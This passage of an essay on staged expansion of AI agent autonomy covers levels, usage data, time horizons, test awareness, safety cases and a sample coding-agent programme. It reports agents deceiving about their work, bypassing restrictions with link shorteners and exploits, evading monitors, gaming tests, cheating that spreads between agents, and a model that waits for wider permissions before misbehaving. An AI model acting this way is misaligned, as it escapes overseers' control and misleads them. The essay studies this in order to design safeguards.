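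*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these levels and cites the SAE levels of driving automation as a precedent. But a Level 4 car has a defined operational design domain (ODD), while an agent's level doesn't specify its task, so a Level 4 agent could be sorting holiday photographs or moving money. Feng and colleagues partly address this by proposing that an outside body issue certificates, each of which would set an agent's maximum level of autonomy with particular tools in a particular environment. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate.

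They also suggest a way to find an agent's level. Testers first run it without help, then add user involvement until its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 90 percent and the agent reaches it alone, it counts as Level 5. This measures how much help the agent needs, but a company deciding on permissions also needs to know what the agent does when it fails, because it might give up or it might delete the user's files.

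*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines autonomy separately from permission to act. An agent may have permission to take part in a payment, for example, but only at an autonomy level where a person must confirm it. The levels run from A0, where the agent can only observe, to A4, where it can act alone within set bounds and delegate limited authority to other agents.

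### How users widen autonomy in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, users have to approve each action. They can switch on automatic approval, and they can interrupt the agent while it works. Experienced users did more of both:

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
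|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions of experience) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise the agent. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

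The study reports how long the agent worked unsupervised by date, but not by users' experience. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in early autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026. This threshold then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. The increase was smooth across model releases, so better models are probably not the whole explanation. Regular users may also have trusted the agent more and given it harder tasks.

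Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Claude also limited its own autonomy by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

Anthropic also sampled 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built on Claude. About 80 percent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73 percent appeared to have a human involved, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. But agents take many actions. If each one had an independent 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, an agent that took 100 would have a better than even chance of doing something it couldn't undo:

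1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

In practice, irreversible actions probably cluster in certain jobs, so many agents would take none and a few would take many. Humans were involved in 67 percent of actions on complex tasks, compared with 87 percent on the simplest. Claude made these classifications and sometimes detected a human where there was none, so the true percentages were probably lower.

### Is users' trust evidence of safety?

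Users' growing trust is weak evidence of safety, but it has some value because experienced users have seen hundreds of results and their higher interruption rate suggests that many are still watching. Programming also suits this kind of supervision, since users can run the code and undo most changes.

But users can only react to failures they notice. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. The agents evaded monitoring in about 2 percent of sessions and seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 percent. One agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one it failed to convert. If 2 percent of sessions include such misrepresentation, someone with 750 sessions would have been misled in about 15 of them, and each undetected case could have increased their trust.

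One person's experience is also too short to rule out rare accidents. By the rule of three, 750 sessions without a serious accident are compatible with a rate of up to 0.4 percent:

3 / 750 = 0.004

A company whose staff run 10,000 sessions a day could then have 40 accidents a day. Pooling records from thousands of users would give a much better estimate, as long as someone counts the failures.

The experienced users are also a favourable sample, because people whose agent destroyed something important in their first week may have quit before session 750. Some who stayed may have turned on automatic approval mainly because clicking "approve" is tedious.

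People also extend trust from one dimension to another more readily than the evidence justifies. Someone who has watched an agent edit code for months may feel ready to let it answer customers' emails. But the user could inspect and undo the code changes, so those months are weak evidence of how well the agent will handle emails that go out immediately, much as city driving is weak evidence of how well a robotaxi will handle freeways.

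A better measure would be how many harmful actions users stopped and how many they missed. Anthropic reports that the most common reason for interruptions (32 percent) was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Some of those corrections may have prevented damage, but the category doesn't separate them from ordinary programming advice.

### What METR's time horizon measures

Anthropic argues that models can already handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It compares the length of Claude's turns with the "time horizon" from METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models. The time horizon measures how difficult a task a model can complete.

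Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then give the same tasks to AI models. They fit a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. The horizon expresses difficulty in human working time, so a model with a ten-hour horizon might finish a ten-hour task in twenty minutes.

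GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. In February 2026 the highest estimate was 14 hours 30 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.6. METR then corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and would put that estimate as low as 11.6 hours. It also warned that its results were becoming more sensitive to the choice of analysis, because its tasks were becoming too easy for the best models. Developers have since released stronger models, which are even harder to measure with the same tasks.

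A long time horizon does not show that it is safe to give a model a permission. To begin with, 50 percent is a very low standard for unsupervised work. Opus 4.6's 80 percent horizon was only 1 hour 3 minutes. If the curve has the usual logistic form, these two points determine the rest of it. With t as the task length in minutes:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / 870)^0.53)

For a 99 percent chance of success, the task length is about 9 seconds. This extrapolates too far to take literally, but it illustrates how a model can have a time horizon of many hours and still be unreliable on short tasks.

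The measure also counts all failures equally, whether an agent gives up or wipes a customer's database. As Anthropic points out, the tests have no real-world consequences, so they don't measure how much damage a failure would do. An agent could even complete a task by means its user would have forbidden. A more capable agent may be better at finding such means, so giving it the same permission can be more dangerous.

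### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages in September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organisations received it first, with paying customers and developers to follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity capabilities. Later that month, OpenAI decided against releasing the next model, which was supposed to be better at working alone.

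Earlier, OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI kept a larger training run on hold until August 28, when it had stricter security requirements in place. According to OpenAI's safety overview, staff could use GPT-6 Astra internally only after it passed an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

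OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but confirmed on September 28 that it would not. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help.

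Those two faults matter especially for an agent that works alone. At Feng and colleagues' Level 4, the user relies on the agent to recognise a consequential action and ask for approval, and has no chance to refuse if the agent doesn't ask. If the agent also deceives people, its own reports can't be used as evidence for giving it more freedom.

Refusing a step before release is easier than withdrawing it afterwards, because no customers depend on the model yet. But OpenAI judged its own model against its own standard, as Waymo does, so outsiders can't tell whether the decision was close or obvious.

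### Anthropic's suspension of live internet access

Anthropic withdrew a permission it had already granted when it paused some training in the summer of 2026, after Claude took unauthorised actions during tests. In one case, an outside company's test environment had mistakenly allowed internet access, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic reassigned some teams and required them to meet security criteria before returning to their earlier work.

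Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic classifier the company built. If a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

On October 9, Anthropic reported a different set of problems in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It also worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

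*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The company judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September. Like Waymo's harmless drives into construction zones, they were still useful warnings of more serious failures, because an agent that gets around a small restriction may also get around one that protects something important.

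They also show why a safeguard against escapes is not enough. A classifier that looks for unexpected internet access could easily miss an agent that misuses access its testers deliberately gave it.

The suspension means Anthropic can learn less about how its models behave on real websites. A copy of a website may lack the restriction or flaw that prompts the bad behaviour, and a model may recognise the copy as a test. Anthropic could still test on live websites by having a person approve each consequential action, much as Waymo keeps specialists at the wheel on freeways. This would be slow, though, and would provide less evidence about how Claude behaves unsupervised.

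## What would step-by-step expansion require of AI agents?

AI agents meet some of the five conditions for an informative step better than aircraft do, but meet others less well than cars do. Companies can measure agents quickly and stop them at once. But an agent's permissions often widen in jumps, its developer may replace the underlying model every few months, and some models detect when they are being tested.

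### Distance between permissions

A company can raise some of an AI agent's limits gradually, such as how long it may work, but giving it permission to deploy code is a jump, like allowing a robotaxi onto freeways.

Even when a limit is raised gradually, an agent's behavior can change suddenly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped at a restriction and returned to the user, but this one often kept trying, and once got around a restriction after about an hour. A company that had tested it only in half-hour sessions would probably have seen nothing wrong and had little reason to worry about doubling the limit.

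Moving an agent from a copy of a system to the real one is also a jump. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* treats evidence from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, as specific to that environment. Success there may justify allowing small, closely monitored and preferably reversible actions on the live system, but not granting full permissions at once.

### Precursors that an agent can hide

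An agent can give many warning signs before it does serious harm, such as blocked attempts to use a forbidden tool or false reports about its own work. Companies can count these signs, just as robotaxi operators count near misses. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, which can give a more direct warning than anything aircraft or cars offer. A monitor, often a second AI model, can sometimes read this reasoning and spot a harmful plan in advance.

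But an agent, unlike an aircraft or a car, can conceal what testers need to see by leaving a plan out of its written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that many of the properties that let monitors catch agents are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when testers told them a monitor was watching, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

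A monitor that checks one action at a time can miss a dangerous sequence. OpenAI describes long tasks in which each action looked acceptable but the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. Its newer monitor reviews the whole sequence and can pause the session.

### Measurement and recovery

For common faults, agents are closer to aircraft, because a company can log every action and analyse the results within hours. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to study four OpenAI models. With that much data, they expected to detect new misbehaviour occurring in only 3 of every 100,000 responses. A company that gives its agent a few hundred tasks a week has to wait much longer for evidence about rare faults, as robotaxi operators do. Some harm also appears late. If an agent introduces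 a security flaw in March and nobody discovers it until September, the company may have widened the agent's permissions twice by then.

Expansion is easier to reverse for AI agents than for aircraft or robotaxis, at least when the agents' work stays inside a company. Engineers can restore an earlier version of a program in minutes. They can also withdraw a permission from every agent at once, whereas doing the same to robotaxis could strand cars in traffic. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) accordingly proposes standing permissions for routine, easily reversed tasks, and permissions that change with the risk in fields such as healthcare.

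Actions that reach other people are harder to undo. OpenAI's long-running model once posted a result publicly, against its instructions. The company quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already seen and used the result. Once an agent sends an email or reveals a password, its operator has no room to recover, much like the G650's crew near the ground.

### A system that keeps changing

Agents fall furthest short on the fifth condition. A robotaxi's software also changes often, but an agent's behaviour can change when its instructions, tools or memory do, even if the model stays the same. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) addresses whether an old authorisation is still valid after such a change.

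Rates of misbehaviour can change a lot from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, including producing banned content and deceiving users about tools. The rates of 11 of them changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

### Models that recognise a test

Measuring an aircraft doesn't change the speed at which it flutters, but an AI model may behave differently when a situation looks like a test. A good result then shows only how the model behaves in situations that look like tests.

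AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on tests of models before their release. In one of them, 凤凰网科技 reports, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

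Considering the possibility of a test is different from acting on it. But the 96 percent figure means that testers can no longer assume the two settings are alike. If a developer runs 1,000 tests without a harmful action, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3 percent:

3 / 1,000 = 0.003

If the model behaves better whenever it considers that it might be in a test, only the other 40 cases are evidence about ordinary use:

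3 / 40 = 0.075

The bound is now 7.5 percent, 25 times as high. Even this assumes that the model had no suspicion in those 40 cases, but it may have had one without writing it down.

It is still unclear how much test awareness changes behaviour. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes taking a task on which models often cheat and adding a line stating that it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. A developer who relied on the labelled version would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating almost fivefold. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

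In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction, with six models responding worse to warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety evaluations than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured made a large one. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

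The two findings may be compatible, because the line added to Fable's task also revealed what the benchmark measured. If so, a model's guess about the purpose of a test matters more than its awareness of being tested. That would make the effect harder for developers to correct for, since right and wrong guesses require opposite corrections.

Anthropic's reviewers found signs inside its models that test awareness had shaped a particular choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts and 36 percent of Opus 5.5's. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company gave little or no estimate of whether those choices were safer or by how much.

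A model can also mistake reality for a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an AISI security evaluation in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in it. In reconstructions, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it believes the setting is simulated. So a harmful action in a test should count heavily against widening an agent's permissions, and a clean result should count for less than the number of tests suggests.

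The best evidence comes from situations taken from ordinary work, because they look like it. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an older model and had its successor write the next reply. The new model identified a conversation as a possible test about as often as it later did in real use. The team also predicted how often each kind of misbehaviour would occur after release and then checked the predictions, much as the X-29's engineers did with loads. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst was for a form of cheating called "calculator hacking", which the team predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses and found in 35.2.

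This is harder for agents, because a replay has to imitate every system the agent interacts with. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) suggests another remedy, which is to remove descriptions of particular tests and monitoring methods from models' training text. Cam acknowledges that the case for doing this still rests mostly on intuition and conceptual arguments.

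### From one agent to many

AI agents that share their work can pick up bad behaviour by watching one another. Robotaxis do not learn this way, although cars with the same software can all fail at the same road closure. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether bad behaviour spreads between agents in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the design and analysis of each in advance.

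Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, which correct code would fail. The instructions were not to write code merely to satisfy a test, and to report a task that could not be completed. Agents worked alone in some experiments, and in others could read a shared record of teammates' code, usually with labels showing which submissions had been accepted.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
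|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected 171 of 172 | 34% |

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. After three further rounds, 30 percent of agents were cheating in networks where the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12 percent in networks where they posted warnings.

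A record from single agents therefore says little about a team. Even if only 1 agent in 1,000 cheats when working alone, at least one of 256 will do so in nearly a quarter of rounds:

1 − 0.999²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.23

The solo record contains no evidence about what the other 255 do next.

The 94 percent figure is not a forecast for real companies, because most of the experiments used one model, the first cheat was usually planted, and every task had a faulty test that honest code could not pass. A teammate's cheat also showed the others a method that worked. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem. Still, the results are a good reason to test again before each increase in the number of agents. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it has passed hidden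 tests, so that a cheat is never recorded as a success.

### A programme for a coding agent

Imagine a software company that gives a coding agent 500 tasks a week. It defines a harmful action as one that damages data, weakens security or breaks an explicit rule. It could widen the agent's permissions in four stages:

| Stage | Entry test | Precursor | Stop rule | Return rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
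| 1. Proposes changes, which a person applies | 300 replayed past tasks, none harmful | False reports about test results | False reports in over 1% of a week's tasks | Find the cause, then pass the failed tasks and 300 new ones |
| 2. Edits an isolated copy | 500 reviewed proposals, none harmful | Blocked attempts to leave the copy | One successful attempt | Close the gap, then complete 500 clean tasks at stage 1 |
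| 3. Merges low-risk changes into the main program | 3,000 clean tasks at stage 2 | Reviewers find merges that were not low-risk | One harmful merge | Recheck earlier merges, then complete 3,000 clean tasks at stage 2 |
| 4. Deploys to users, with automatic rollback | 3,000 clean merges, and rollback of 300 planted faults | More deployments need a rollback | One failed rollback | Repair it, then repeat the whole entry test |

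The company has to list beforehand which changes count as low-risk, such as edits to help pages and display text, because an agent that classifies its own changes can widen its own permissions. At stage 4, the agent would deploy its changes to perhaps 1 percent of users first. When a stop rule applies, every agent running the same model goes back a stage, including those that have made no mistakes.

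Two months of work yield about 4,300 tasks. If none is harmful, the rule of three gives:

3 / 4,300 ≈ 0.0007

That is an upper bound of about 1 in 1,400 on the rate of harmful actions, which meets the target of 1 in 1,000. A single harmful action would raise the bound to about 1 in 900, and the agent would miss the target.

A rate of 1 in 1,000 still allows 26 harmful actions a year. The company may accept that when a person reviews each change, but hardly when the agent deploys to customers. To bound the rate at 1 in 100,000, it would need 300,000 clean tasks, which would take more than 11 years:

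300,000 / 500 = 600 weeks

This is why stage 4 also tests the rollback system. If that system catches all 300 planted faults, it probably misses no more than 1 in 100. Combined with an agent that causes harm at most once in 1,000 tasks, this gives:

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

The shortcut works only if the system catches the agent's own faults as reliably as the planted ones. Faults written by people may be poor substitutes. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but copied the experimenters' versions in only 11 of 84. The company should therefore plant faults that agents have produced. It also has to exclude from the shortcut any actions that can't be rolled back, such as sending customers' data elsewhere, and keep requiring a person's approval for them.

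### Replacing the model every two months

Stage 1 takes this agent one week and stage 2 takes six, so it starts merging changes in week 8. It would qualify to deploy after week 13. If the company replaces the model every two months and restarts at stage 1 each time, the agent merges changes for less than two weeks with each model and never deploys.

The company could instead apply the old model's record to the new model. But if the new model were 1.5 times as likely to cause harm, a bound of 1 in 1,400 would rise to about 1 in 950, and the company would have no new evidence of the change.

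It would be better for the company to replay 3,000 recorded tasks with the new model in isolated copies, many at a time, while the old model keeps its permissions and does the live work. The new model then needs a shorter period of live tasks at each stage. Replays can't fully replace live tasks, because the largest errors in Williams and colleagues' predictions came mainly from differences between the replay and the real environment. The earlier test of the rollback system still partly applies because that system has not changed, but a more capable model may be better at getting past it.

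The company could also keep deploying the older model until its successor qualifies. The company would give up some capability, as an airline does when it keeps flying a proven type of aircraft.

### Published proposals for staged autonomy

Several recent proposals make it harder to widen an agent's autonomy than to narrow it, much as in a flight-test control room. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) gives an agent a separate level of autonomy for each skill. The agent moves up a level only with evidence of competence and a person's recorded authorisation, and moves down automatically when quality falls. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) adds a check on the people who authorise promotions. If reviewers approve in seconds, never open the evidence and reject nothing for three months, the system suspends further unattended work for the capability under review.

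*Soei* (2026) comes closest to the coding programme above. It defines five levels, from an agent that only suggests code to one that merges and deploys unattended, and specifies the evidence required for each. An agent loses its level for a class of tasks if a measurement crosses its threshold, for example after a model upgrade. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) describes four broader stages and also ties progress to demonstrated reliability.

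*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working system for scientific computing at an early stage of step-by-step expansion. Its agents can read data and edit files in a user's own workflow without approval, but a person has to approve every job they submit. Its developers plan to use records of failures and corrections to decide whether agents could, for instance, resubmit a repaired job unattended.

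The proposals disagree about whether good performance should raise an agent's final limit. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* argues for a ceiling that good performance cannot raise, though an agent can earn more authority beneath it. This guards against treating thousands of harmless small tasks as evidence of how an agent would handle a large one. Someone will eventually want to raise the ceiling and will need evidence to justify it, so the rule mainly ensures that a person makes that decision deliberately.

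A safety case could set out such evidence. Feng and colleagues would base their certificates on a related "autonomy case", in which a developer argues that an agent will act at a given level of autonomy and no higher. The certifying body would check the claim with private tests. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that researchers have recommended safety cases as a key input to decisions about releasing AI.

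Aviation's approach to step-by-step expansion does not transfer easily to AI agents. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that traditional safety cases rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, which AI systems tend to lack. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the foundations of existing AI safety cases and calls for attention to risk throughout a system's life. For an agent, that would include the risks from each new model and permission.

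A safety case also has to affect a decision. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that its models lacked the ability to pursue hidden aims. They could not tell whether the company had used the argument in its decision to release Gemini 2.5 or had meant it only as research. A staged programme avoids this ambiguity if it specifies the evidence each permission depends on.

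### Is staging too slow?

A company that spends three months clearing an agent for wider use may lose customers to a rival that skips this step. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, warns that competition may also push developers towards models that no longer reason in readable text, which would remove one of the few direct early signs of trouble.

The wait depends on the number of tasks required, and companies can run many at once. At 5,000 tasks a week, the 3,000 needed for stage 3 take about four days. Early stages can also prevent worse delays. While only a limited group of staff was using its long-running model, OpenAI found failures that its tests had missed. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved its monitoring and then restored limited access. In replays, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and what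 they missed was minor. But these replays covered failures OpenAI already knew about, and a few weeks without incident can establish little, as Waymo's June remedy shows.

That answer won't persuade a company that expects to be lucky, or one whose customers would bear most of the harm. Aircraft manufacturers face the same temptation, but every airliner has to meet the flutter rule, so none can get ahead by skipping it. So competition is a stronger objection to voluntary staging than to staging under rules that apply to every company.

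### A system that waits

The more serious objection is that a model might behave well, giving no warning, until its permissions are wide enough for bad behaviour to succeed. Explosive flutter in a wing also comes with little warning, but the model's bad behaviour would be strategically timed.

More clean tasks would not help. Say a company starts out 89 percent confident that its agent is sound, with a 10 percent chance that it is careless and causes harm once in 1,000 tasks, and a 1 percent chance that it is waiting. After 4,300 clean tasks, the company can almost rule out carelessness:

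e^(−4.3) ≈ 0.014

But the chance that the agent is waiting has risen slightly:

0.01 / (0.89 + 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.014) ≈ 0.011

A trustworthy agent and one that is waiting for wider permissions before it misbehaves would produce the same record. The company could try to trick the agent by giving it what look like wide permissions in an isolated copy of the real system. But a test has to keep the agent's actions from doing real harm, which a real deployment can't guarantee, so a capable enough model could look for that difference.

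One reply is that today's models don't seem able to hide so consistently, though this will become less convincing as models improve. Current models misbehave in tests, misjudge what the tests are for, and reveal new faults in limited use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misbehaviour across all of a model's conduct is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, partly because of experience with earlier models. It also lists reasons for doubt, including that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow and that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

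The better reply is to accept that a clean record cannot rule out a system that is waiting to misbehave, and to use the record only to check for the faults it can reveal. The company then sets each limit by asking how much damage the agent could do if the record were misleading, and whether safeguards outside the model would prevent that damage. For the coding agent, a tested rollback could justify deploying to 1 percent of users, but no number of clean deployments would justify letting the agent switch off the rollback.
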